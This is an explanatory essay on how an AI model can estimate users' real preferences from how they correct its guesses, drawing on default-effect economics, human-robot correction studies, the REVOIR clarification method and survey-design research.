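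If a booking can only attract people to the booked seat, the 40% who switched from the aisle to the window would have taken the window whichever seat was booked. Likewise, the 30% who switched from the window to the aisle would always take the aisle. The remaining 30% are followers, who keep whichever seat they get. Among the 70% who choose consistently, 57% (40 out of 70) prefer the window. The share of all travellers who prefer the window must lie between 40%, if every follower prefers the aisle, and 70%, if every follower prefers the window.

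This reasoning comes from Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2020. It needs only one choice from each person, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance who the followers are. It rests on four assumptions:

- What a traveller prefers does not depend on which seat the assistant booked. This fails if the booking changes the preference, or if the traveller has good reason to treat it as advice.
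- The travellers who get a window booking are like those who get an aisle booking. The coin toss ensures this. An assistant that books the window for people with a history of window seats would be comparing two different groups.
- People who would choose the same seat under either booking want that seat. This fails if something else misleads them both times, such as a seat map that hides the extra charge for the window.
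- A booking never drives people away from the booked seat. This fails for a traveller who distrusts the assistant and rejects whatever it picks.

The assistant can randomly assign one default more often than the other. Goldin and Reck show that the method still works if the chance of each default varies between groups, as long as the comparison is within groups. An assistant that thinks a certain kind of traveller probably prefers the window could book it for a random nine in ten of them and the aisle for the rest. It would learn more slowly than with an even split, but make fewer bad bookings.

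People who reject whatever they get always pull the estimate towards one half. Suppose 10% of travellers switch to the window when the assistant books the aisle and to the aisle when it books the window. The method counts them once on each side. Only 30% of travellers would then always take the window and 20% always the aisle, so the true window share among consistent travellers would be 60%, not the estimated 57%. An estimate above one half is therefore a minimum. People who reject whatever they get affect the range for the whole population more than they affect this estimate. If the assistant has no limit on how many such people there are, it can conclude only that at least 10% of travellers prefer the window.

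Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their sample, 49.1% of employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 85.9% were in it when the company enrolled them automatically. If automatic enrolment deterred nobody who would otherwise have joined, 49.1% would be in the plan under either default and 14.1% would be out of it. Of these employees, whose choice did not depend on the default, 77.7% preferred to be in the plan. The company did not randomise the default, so the comparison assumes that people hired before and after the change were similar, which the records support.

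Madrian and Shea thought that some employees had taken the default as advice, which would threaten the first assumption. Goldin and Reck doubt that this mattered much, because employees whom the company had not enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the new default rate. They might have done so if they had read it as a recommendation.

### What the followers would choose

Extending the 57% to all travellers requires assuming that whether people follow the default is unrelated to what they prefer. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence. If it holds, 57% of those who follow the default prefer the window too.

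There is good reason to doubt this, because people with little at stake are close to indifferent and more likely to keep a default. Suppose the value travellers place on a window over an aisle follows a bell curve, and everyone switches if the gain exceeds the same fixed effort. If 40% always choose the window and 30% always choose the aisle, then only 51% of the followers, who keep whichever seat is the default, and 55% of all travellers prefer the window.

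The pension data show how much the answer depends on such assumptions. In the table, "swayed" employees are those whose enrolment depended on the default.

| Assumption about the employees | Swayed employees who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Some may do the opposite of any default | 0–100% | 35–100% |
| Defaults only attract | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Defaults only attract, and employees who prefer to enrol are no more easily swayed | 0–78% | 49–78% |
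| Swayed and consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, employees follow the default when they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |
| Swayed and consistent employees have the same preferences overall | 78% | 78% |

The last row is the least plausible. When employees were grouped by pay, age, sex and race, groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred to enrol. Goldin and Reck take this as evidence that the swayed employees were less keen on the plan than the consistent ones. Even so, each of the three assumptions that yield a single figure implies that most employees wanted to be in the plan.

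Another way to learn about followers is to change how easily a default sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest adding time pressure, simplifying forms, or asking some people to memorise a ten-digit number while they choose. The method focuses on people who follow the default in the harder condition but choose for themselves in the easier one.

White and colleagues' charity experiment offers a rough test. In its repeat, when people had two seconds to choose, 86% donated under a donation default and 32% under the opposite default. By the reasoning above, 46% of people chose consistently, and 70% of those preferred to donate. With unlimited time the figures were 74% and 57%, so 83% chose consistently and 69% of those preferred to donate. The extra time therefore led another 37% of people to choose consistently, and about 68% of those preferred to donate. In this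 case, the people who had followed the default seem to have wanted much the same as everyone else. In the first run, however, slightly more people with unlimited time donated when the default was not to, so the formula gives the impossible result that 107% of them chose consistently. Either chance differences between the groups were large or the default put some people off.

Knowing what people who keep a default prefer does not show whether the default harmed them. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) compares models in which people keep a pension default because of the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention or anchoring. The best default and the size of its benefit depended on the model and on which of a person's choices the analyst counts as evidence of what is good for them. *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*,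 a later paper by Goldin and Reck, finds that the best policy tends to minimise the number of people who need to opt out if the default effect reflects a real preference, and to make people choose for themselves if it reflects a mistake.

Under the coin toss, followers include both travellers who sensibly keep the window because switching isn't worth two minutes and travellers who overlooked the seat. Further experiments can help to tell them apart. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as matching half of what they saved. After further interventions, Blumenstock and colleagues attributed the effect mostly to a bias towards the present and to the mental effort of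 thinking through different ways of saving.

### Working back from a changed number

For prices and other amounts, random guesses can reveal how far people stop short. Suppose travellers correct a guessed limit of $60 to $84, and a guess of $140 to $116. In the anchor-weight formula, y = (1 − w)θ + w·g, the true limit θ is the same in both cases, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

116 − 84 = w × (140 − 60), so w = 32 / 80 = 0.4.

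Putting w back into the formula gives θ = (84 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = $100. From the first correction alone, the assistant could not have told whether the traveller wanted $84 and had no bias, or wanted $100 and under-corrected.

One traveller can't easily supply both corrections, because the first would influence the second. The assistant would have to give different guesses to different travellers and compare the average corrections. That works well if everyone has the same w. If w varies, the slope still gives its average, but the estimate of θ can be wrong. If, for example, half the travellers have a limit of $80 and a w of 0.2, and the other half have a limit of $120 and a w of 0.6, their average corrections are $80 after the low guess and $112 after the high one. Those averages give the right average w of 0.4, but they put the average limit at $93 instead of $100. The travellers with the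 higher limit adjust less from the guess, so they count for less in the estimate.

Errors about individuals are larger. The traveller with the $120 limit changes $60 to $84, and correcting this with the average w gives an estimate of $100. The one with the $80 limit changes $60 to $76, which gives an estimate of $87. Estimating a separate w for each traveller may not help much, because measures of how easily a given person is swayed are unreliable.

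A w measured on one topic can also be wrong for another. Suppose w is 0.4 for hotel prices but only 0.1 for departure times, because most people know when they like to leave. A traveller who wants to fly at 10:00 changes the assistant's guess of 8:00 to 9:48. If the assistant applied the w for prices, it would infer 11:00, which is further from the traveller's preference than 9:48.

If w depends on the size of the error, two guesses may not be enough. Suppose travellers want $100 but stop correcting as soon as they reach anything between $90 and $110. They change $60 to $90 and $140 to $110, and the formula correctly gives $100, but only because the guesses are equally far above and below it. If the assistant had guessed $20 and $60, the travellers would have changed both to $90, and it would have concluded that w was zero and that they wanted exactly $90. A third guess can expose the problem.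 With a constant w of 0.4, travellers would change a guess of $20 to $68, but with an acceptable range they would change it to $90.

Travellers who leave the guess unchanged also make w harder to estimate. Suppose w is 0.4 for everyone, half want $80 and half want $120, and nobody bothers to correct an error of $20 or less. After a guess of $60, those who want $80 leave it and those who want $120 change it to $96. After a guess of $140, those who want $120 leave it and those who want $80 change it to $104. The assistant would estimate w at 0.1 from the corrections alone, or at 0.55 if it also treated the unchanged guesses as corrected values. It needs to model the decision to correct separately from the size of the correction.

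Random guesses also can't show whether travellers moved towards the guess because it anchored them or because they thought it was informed, since they may not know that it is random. An assistant could learn more by sometimes asking for a limit without offering a guess and checking whether the answers average $100.

### Planting known errors

The coin toss puts only loose limits on the correction rate, c. In the seat example, 30% of travellers changed the window to the aisle. If none of the followers wanted the aisle, everyone who did want it corrected the booking, and c is 1. If all of the followers wanted it, c is 0.5. An assistant can measure c more directly by putting a known error into a draft and checking whether the person finds it, as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures.

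For example, a traveller asks for a Tuesday flight and the assistant drafts an itinerary for Wednesday. If travellers catch 60 of 100 such errors, c is about 0.6 for errors of that kind. If they also corrected 30 dates that the assistant got wrong by accident, the assistant can estimate that it made 30 / 0.6 = 50 accidental date errors, and that 20 are still uncorrected.

The estimate is accurate only if people catch the planted errors about as often as the accidental ones. People checking emissions figures caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules. If someone planted mistyped digits in work that contained 100 rule errors, they would see 31 corrections, divide by 0.82 and estimate that there were about 38 errors. They would think the checkers had missed about 7 errors, when the true number was 69.

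Measuring c precisely for one person takes more deliberate errors by the assistant than most people would tolerate. If a traveller catches 12 of 20, the 95% interval for their rate runs from about 39% to 78%. With 100 errors and the same catch rate, it would run from about 50% to 69%. Pooling across users solves this, but the pooled rate may not fit any one person.

Planting errors also creates work. If the assistant plants 100 errors and users catch 60, users have made 60 extra corrections. The assistant must then fix the other 40 before anyone acts on them, so it can plant errors only in drafts it can still change. Users who notice the additional mistakes may also trust the assistant less and check more carefully, which would make the measured c higher than the rate in ordinary use.

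Researchers can ask participants for consent and explain any deception afterwards. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from people who supervised a robot that made deliberate errors. The researchers misled participants about how the robot worked and what their bonus depended on, but told them the truth at the end. An ethics board had approved the study. If a company secretly planted errors in its customers' travel plans, those customers would have none of these protections unless the company added them. The company could ask users to opt in to occasional tests, though those who agreed might check more carefully than those who refused.

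This method of planting errors works best for facts, such as dates and names. To plant an error about a preference, the assistant would have to book a seat that contradicts something the traveller has said, and the traveller might decide that they like the seat.

### Modelling when people step in

Some learners try to infer a person's threshold for correcting from the corrections they make. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE, people are modeled as stepping in when the gain they expect outweighs the effort, so the learner can attribute some of their inaction to approval and some to avoiding effort. In simulation, the method learned well from few corrections. In two of the tasks, after ten rounds of training, the robot succeeded as often as the expert program that had been correcting it.

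Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the method on a real robot arm, which had to fit an eight-sided block through a tight matching hole. The arm's initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not finish the task. A person then supervised the arm over several rounds of three attempts each, taking over with a game controller whenever they chose. After four rounds the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods tested for comparison improved little.

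A further study tested whether the model described real people's behaviour. Ten participants supervised the arm and intervened in roughly 30–40% of cases. The model predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicted no intervention and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Participants had first watched three of the robot's attempts, so they knew roughly what to expect. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and leave mistaken expectations to future work.

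MILE's main weakness for recovering preferences is that it does not learn how much effort intervening takes. The researchers set this value by hand for each task. If they set it too low, the learner mistakes inaction due to effort for approval. Data from a single set-up may not reveal the right value, because a large gain that takes a lot of effort can produce the same inaction as a small gain that takes little. Making it easier for some randomly chosen people to step in would help to separate gain from effort, much as simpler forms would in Goldin and Reck's method.

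MILE also takes only the current moment into account, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* uses the whole path. Its data are 3,585 corrections that 120 people made while a robot arm placed shapes in coloured holes. A neural network used seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal, to learn to predict when people would step in. The learner then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the timing of a correction. For each hole the person might have wanted, it calculated the probability that someone with that goal would have stepped in at that moment. Someone who wants a hole on the far side of the board, for instance, might object sooner than someone who wants the hole next to the one the arm is approaching.

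For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, timing helped the learner estimate the goal when it had only the point where the person grabbed the arm and the direction in which they began to push. When the researchers included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position alone. Timing also didn't help once the person had finished the correction, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole.

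The seven features predicted people's interventions better than a standard measure of how efficient the path was, which is further evidence that the wish to correct depends on more than the size of the error. But the researchers tested the method on recorded data, and no robot has yet used it while working with a person. They also relied on knowing which hole was right each time to train the model. To learn from how quickly a traveller objects to a seat, an assistant would first need examples where it knew what the traveller wanted.

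Other methods account for the effort of giving feedback but assume that the feedback is accurate. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses whether to request approval, a correction, a ranking or some other kind of feedback. It weighs how much it would learn from each against the effort required and how likely the person is to respond. The method learned efficiently in four simulated settings. It could handle a traveller who doesn't answer, but it would be misled by one who raises a $150 limit to $180 when they want $200.

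### Edits that are right but misleading

An accurate correction can still be a bad training example. *Actionable Feedback* examined 30,000 medical notes that software drafted from consultations and clinicians then edited. It estimates that in more than 45% of the notes, clinicians added at least one detail that the model's input did not support. The clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to the patient's family. Training a model to produce the edited note from the original input would teach it to invent test results. The same problem arises when a traveller moves a flight to Thursday because a friend has just rung, since the assistant could not have inferred Thursday from the original request.

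The researchers could not release the real edits, so they built a substitute from 5,821 hospital admissions in a public dataset. Three small language models drafted summaries of each patient's stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's actual summary. Nurse practitioners checked a sample of 25 edits and judged them all reasonable.

After training on the edited summaries, all three models covered more of what clinicians had written, but their output was less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and another's from 2.92 to 1.95. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 to find and undo unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage and lost little or no accuracy.

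Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model in nine cases.

A second filter also removed personal edits, such as a preference for bullet points, because the researchers wanted drafts that would suit clinicians in general. These edits were much harder to identify. The program's labels agreed with the experts' majority view in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in 16. For an assistant that serves one person, personal edits are some of the best evidence about θ, so it should keep them and remove only the edits that depend on facts it could not have known.

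Filtering applies only to the changes people made and doesn't account for errors they missed, so an assistant would still need an estimate of c to decide how much to trust unedited text.

### When there may be nothing to recover

All these methods are meant to recover a preference that existed before the guess. If people construct some preferences while choosing, the 30% of travellers who follow the booking may include some who wanted a particular seat but failed to correct the booking, and others who had no preference until they formed one in response to the booking. Both groups keep whichever seat the assistant books, window or aisle, so randomising the booking can't separate them.

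Goldin and Reck allow for this. They write that if inconsistent choosers have no preference that matters, the analysis should end with the consistent ones. In that case, the 57% is the whole answer, and it is a mistake to ask what share of the followers "really" prefer the window. The models that put the figure at 51% or 57% would still produce a number, because they assume that every follower has a preference.

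The formula for amounts has the same weakness. It returns $100 whether travellers already had a limit of $100 in mind or worked one out after seeing the guess. In both cases, $100 is the guess they would leave unchanged on average. This is useful for choosing the next guess, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted to pay $100 before the assistant suggested a price.

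## When to guess, when to ask, and how to show the guess

An estimate of how often people correct wrong guesses is useful not only after an assistant acts but also before, when it helps determine whether the assistant should guess at all. A wrong guess takes only a quick correction if the person notices it, but if they miss it, they bear its full consequences. The usual argument for guessing considers only the errors people correct.

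### What a missed correction adds to the cost

Suppose a guess is right with probability p. When it is wrong, the person corrects it with probability c, which costs them k in time and attention. Otherwise they live with the error, which costs them L. On average, guessing costs

(1 − p)[ck + (1 − c)L].

Asking costs q, the trouble of answering a question, provided the person knows the answer and gives it accurately.

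Let p be 0.7, k 1, L 10 and q 1. A correction then costs as much as answering a question, and an uncorrected error costs ten times as much. If people correct every error, guessing costs 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, well below the cost of asking. If they correct 60% of errors, guessing costs 0.3 × (0.6 + 4) = 1.38, and asking is cheaper. Guessing wins only if c is above

(L − q / (1 − p)) / (L − k) = (10 − 3.33) / 9 ≈ 74%.

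An assistant that assumes people correct everything will therefore guess in many cases where it should ask. One that uses a single average correction rate will also go wrong. Suppose travellers caught 82% of one kind of mistake and 31% of another, as people did with two kinds of error in the emissions study. The loss from guessing would then be 0.79 for the first kind and 2.16 for the second, so the assistant should guess about the first and ask about the second.

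People may rarely correct an AI's mistakes in everyday decisions. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people reviewed AI recommendations on matters such as buying earbuds or planning a trip. Only six spotted a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, and only one spotted a misreported fact. However, the researchers had supplied the requirements, and people may be quicker to notice when a plan breaks a rule of their own.

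### Errors that last and errors that repeat

The table changes the example one step at a time.

| Situation | Cost of guessing if people object to 60% of errors | Rate above which guessing beats asking |
|---|---|---|
| One trip, guess right 70% of the time | 1.38 | 74% |
| One trip, guess right 90% of the time | 0.46 | Any rate above zero |
| One trip, 70%, and nobody can undo the error | 3.00 | None |
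| Five trips, 70%, with a fresh chance to notice each time | 2.28 | 81% |
| Five trips, 70%, with the same oversight each time | 6.18 | 95% |

When nobody can undo an error, noticing it doesn't help. If the loss from an error is 10, the assistant should then guess only when it is more than 90% sure. If the loss is 100, it should be more than 99% sure. The assistant can sometimes keep an error reversible, for example by holding a booking for a day before paying. In that case, only corrections made within the day count towards c.

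The rows for five trips assume that the assistant asks once and remembers the answer, as well as any correction. One question therefore covers all five trips, while an error that nobody notices is repeated on every trip. This applies to lasting preferences, such as seat choice. The assistant would have to ask about a price ceiling for each trip, so the one-trip comparison still applies to that question.

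People weigh similar considerations when they help each other. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked about 120 people how they would respond to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" when there were one, two or three cabinets. A wrong guess could be trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings were about 20 points higher when the instruction could refer to more than one option, but no higher for three options than for two. The risk of a serious error raised the rating by only about 4 points on average.

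Tsvilodub and colleagues explain such choices using expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. In the travel example, expected regret is 0.3 × 10 = 3 if nobody corrects the error. Their model leaves out later corrections, so it fits the sledgehammer example better than the cabinet example.

Asking a question can also have drawbacks beyond the few seconds it takes to answer. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, point out that in long tasks a question interrupts the person, holds up the work until they reply and, if the agent asks too often, erodes their confidence in it. But they also measured large benefits from asking. When they removed two important details from instructions, Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, completed 38.7% of the tasks within three attempts, and 80.6% when it could ask a simulated user. With one detail missing, the gain was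 much smaller, from 60.5% to 73.7%.

### How REVOIR weighs a question against a guess

REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced in September 2026, makes this comparison during a conversation. In their question-answering test, a user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* without saying whether they mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.

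In this method, a language model first proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores, rescaled to add up to 1, are the assistant's belief, b. The model also drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each possible meaning. The immediate reward of acting, R(b), is the average of those ratings, weighted by the belief, minus a penalty for having to read the answer.

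If the user can reply with a correction, acting also brings information. REVOIR simulates the correction, updates the belief to b′ and works out how good the next answer would be:

value of acting = R(b) + E[R(b′) − cost of the correction],

where E stands for the average over possible users and replies. If the user accepts the first answer, the second part is zero. To value a question, REVOIR simulates the reply to it, updates the belief to b″ and assumes that the assistant then acts:

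value of asking = E[value of acting under b″ − cost of the question − cost of the reply].

It generates five candidate questions and asks the best one only if asking has a higher value than acting. The penalty for a message is zero up to a word limit that the user sets, then rises to 1 at twice that limit.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 30% chance that they mean the remake, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, guessing the 1947 film is worth 0.7. Asking is worth 1 minus the inconvenience to the user, so a question is worthwhile if that inconvenience is less than 0.3. If the user can correct a wrong answer with no effort, guessing is worth 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and even a question that is only slightly inconvenient gains nothing.

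The results fit this reasoning. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the most generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. At the tightest limits, allowing corrections reduced the questions from 1.9 to 1.0, but questions and corrections together came to 2.2. A rival method that kept asking until it was certain enough asked more questions when corrections were allowed, 9.9 instead of 3.9.

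More certainty doesn't always produce a better answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a variant of REVOIR that valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty. When answers were final, the variant asked up to nine questions and still scored slightly below REVOIR. In a separate test on household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences after seeing examples of other users, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked.

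### The correction rate inside REVOIR

Simulating whether each possible user would correct each answer takes a lot of computation, so the question-answering version instead sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the weight of the most likely meaning. In the film example, that is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

If the belief is accurate and the answer follows the likeliest meaning, 0.3 is also the chance that the answer is wrong, so the shortcut amounts to assuming that users correct every wrong answer (c = 1). If they corrected only 60% of wrong answers, acting would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and a question with a penalty of up to 0.12 would be worth asking, but REVOIR would not ask it.

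The shortcut is least safe when the assistant is confident and wrong. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the user meaning the 1947 film, but the user means the remake. Under REVOIR, the answer's value is about 0.95 because it is probably satisfactory, and the estimated chance of a correction is only 5%. If the user misses the error and says nothing, the assistant takes the silence it expected as a sign of satisfaction. Confident errors may be common when people use vague words. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas omitting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to recognise.

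Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated inattentive users. In the main version, these users had a 20% chance at each turn of giving an empty reply, such as telling the assistant to go with its best guess. REVOIR held up well, and still did better than most alternatives when empty replies were much more frequent. But the test covers only replies that contain no information. It doesn't cover users who accept a wrong answer because they missed the mistake, which is the behaviour that lowers c.

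A small check with human annotators gives some indication of how often that might happen. They read 89 finished conversations, each with a note of what the user had meant, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the stated intent. The paper's explanations for the 10 add up to 11, so one of its counts is wrong. The annotators also rejected 7 of the 71 answers the simulated user had accepted.

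If the eight answers that both the annotators and the simulated user rejected were also wrong, the annotators caught 8 of 14 wrong answers, or 57%. If the seven that only the annotators rejected were wrong as well, they caught 15 of 21, or 71%. Both rates are below the 74% in the travel example, although the samples are tiny and the annotators didn't need the answers themselves. The simulated user was stricter than the annotators, so the benchmark may make relying on corrections look safer than it is.

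### Questions influence answers

Asking is less safe than it has looked so far, because, as pollsters have long known, answers depend on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 American presidential election about the issue that had mattered most to voters. When the question listed five issues, 58% chose the economy. When people had to answer in their own words, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that wasn't on the list. The list may have reminded some people of what they cared about and steered others away from it, so neither percentage is clearly the true one.

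The wording of a question also affects the answer. In another Pew Research Center poll, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that thousands of American troops might be killed or injured. An assistant that asks "Would you like a window seat?" may get a different answer if it adds that the traveller would have to climb over two people to get out. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so "Window or aisle?" is a better question than "Shall I book the window?"

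The order of the options has a smaller effect. Pew Research Center (2019) found that changing the order of a list made a difference of 15 percentage points in one case, but the average across 21 surveys was 3 points. An assistant can shuffle the options for different users, which spreads this bias evenly without removing it from any one answer.

A question can even lead a person to state a preference they don't have. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011; first published in 2006) gives the example of a student who wants cheap, unfurnished housing near the university. A search tool asks whether she prefers a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind, but she knows that apartments are often unfurnished, so she says "apartment". The tool then ranks apartments above the unfurnished studio that would have suited her best.

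Answering questions may also make people less careful afterwards. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and half got the recommendation straight away. Two of the three recommendations broke one requirement in the instructions.

The people who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They were most likely to accept an error on a topic that a question had covered. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves or have someone do it. A recommendation could follow that choice and still miss the one-week deadline for installation.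 Zheng and colleagues suggest that being asked makes people feel that the assistant understands them, and that this feeling extends to things they never discussed. The questions also made the recommendations more personal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored answer.

Suppose one in ten results is still wrong after the assistant asks a question, and people correct 60% of those errors. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.46, slightly more than the 1.38 from guessing. If answering questions lowers the correction rate to 40%, the expected loss from asking rises to 1.64. Asking helps most when the answer settles the whole matter, and less when a long plan follows from it.

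### Showing more than one option

An assistant can also finish the work and show what it might have done instead. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, illustrate the need with a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website and finds it correct, but then has to pay a surcharge at the door. Her check didn't help because nothing on the page suggested that some of her pupils might live out of state.

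The researchers tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants estimated the answer to a research question, saw results from an AI data analyst and then estimated again. In one condition they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen for its extreme result. In the other they saw three or nine defensible analyses side by side.

The main measure was how far people moved from their first estimate towards an extreme result, as a share of the distance between the two. This share, which is much like the anchor weight, w, was 0.28 lower when people saw several analyses instead of one, and their final estimates were probably closer to the middle of the range. They also took over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding. Nine analyses had little clear advantage over three. When people saw only one analysis, they rarely suggested a specific alternative,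 so inviting people to "change anything you like" may achieve little by itself.

A language model can do something similar in a single answer. In one of the REVOIR tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from four versions. Answering this way scored higher than the methods that asked questions, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that their scoring did not penalise length. Participants playing bartenders in Tsvilodub and colleagues' first experiment faced the same choice when a customer asked what drinks they had. They tended to list everything if the menu was short and they didn't know what the customer wanted, but were more likely to ask if it was long.

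For matters of taste, the most useful alternatives may be the ones that remind people of preferences they haven't mentioned. Example-critiquing tools, a type of recommender system, show people concrete options and let them say what is wrong with each. The version by Viappiani and colleagues shows the options that best match what the person has said so far, along with suggestions, which are options that could become the best match if the person stated another preference. When the student has asked only for low rent, the tool shows the cheapest room and suggests the unfurnished studio five minutes from the university. Seeing the studio may prompt her to mention furniture or distance.

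In an online trial with 63 people looking for student housing, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to the ones they started with, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. Both groups went through about three rounds. A supervised study then tested whether 40 students found the right home. After using both versions, the students looked through all 100 apartments and picked the one they really preferred.

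Among students who started without suggestions, 45% had found the apartment they eventually picked as their favourite, and 80% had found it after using the version with suggestions. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, because students who used the versions in the opposite order went from 72% to 67%. Both versions showed six apartments at a time, so the suggestions took no extra space. But the students picked their favourite after seeing the suggestions, so the suggestions may have influenced what they wanted as well as helping them find it.

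For the traveller, this favours showing the window seat, an aisle seat near the front and perhaps a cheaper one at the back, instead of three window seats in neighbouring rows.

### Requiring a choice, or an answer first

If the assistant preselects nothing and makes the traveller choose a seat, it doesn't have to interpret silence. Survey designers have a similar reason to avoid "tick all that apply" lists, since an unticked box can mean "no" or "I didn't read that far". According to Pew Research Center, making people answer every item tends to give more accurate results, especially on sensitive subjects.

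Requiring a choice means everyone has to answer a question, including the 70% of travellers for whom the guess would have been right. Some people will also have no good basis for choosing, as with pension plans that make employees choose.

The assistant can instead ask for the person's own answer and then show its guess. The guess can't have influenced that first answer, which the assistant now has on record, but it can still influence the person's final answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, people who had already given an estimate moved about halfway to the AI's value on average, and time pressure strengthened the AI's influence. Some of that movement may have been learning.

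### Prompts to think before accepting

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people consider a guess before they can accept it. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues made them popular in research on AI advice. As *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises that research, withholding information or making people commit to a judgment first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

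Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on those judgments. They did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may most need a prompt.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested prompts on something closer to an assistant's draft in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to imagine what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

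The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors and did not report a heavier mental load. However, its advantage was statistically significant only over the group that imagined changes, not over the group that had no prompt. Participants thought the less effective prompt was more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. It puts the odds of accurate feedback after the assumptions prompt at 0.45 times the odds with no prompt. It also reverses the order of the four groups and shows people as more accurate on tasks with errors, where the raw results show them as less accurate. The most likely explanation is that the analysis swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the adjusted odds of accurate feedback would be about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt, but until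 someone confirms this, the case for the prompt rests on the weaker raw comparison.

Participants in this experiment had to work out an assumption for themselves. An assistant could state it instead, for instance by writing "assuming you want to be by the window" beside the seat. A stated assumption is less work for the user but easier to skim past. It probably helps more if the user can change the assumption on the spot. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at checking and steering a data analysis when the system broke it into parts and assumptions they could edit.

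### Making errors easier to check and fix

Explanations seem to reduce reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem unaided. Five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, found this pattern. A seat map with the window seat marked is therefore more useful than a paragraph on why that seat is a good choice.

Making a correction easier lowers k, but most of the benefit comes from raising c. If people still correct 60% of errors, halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the expected loss of guessing from 1.38 to 1.29. If the easier correction also raises c to 80%, the expected loss falls to 0.72, and guessing becomes better than asking.

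The choice model suggests such a rise is possible. With β at 2, reducing the effort of a correction from 1 unit to 0.5 raises the share of people who correct a 1.2-unit error from 60% to 80%. It also raises the share who needlessly change a right guess from 12% to 27%, so each correction becomes weaker evidence that the guess was wrong.

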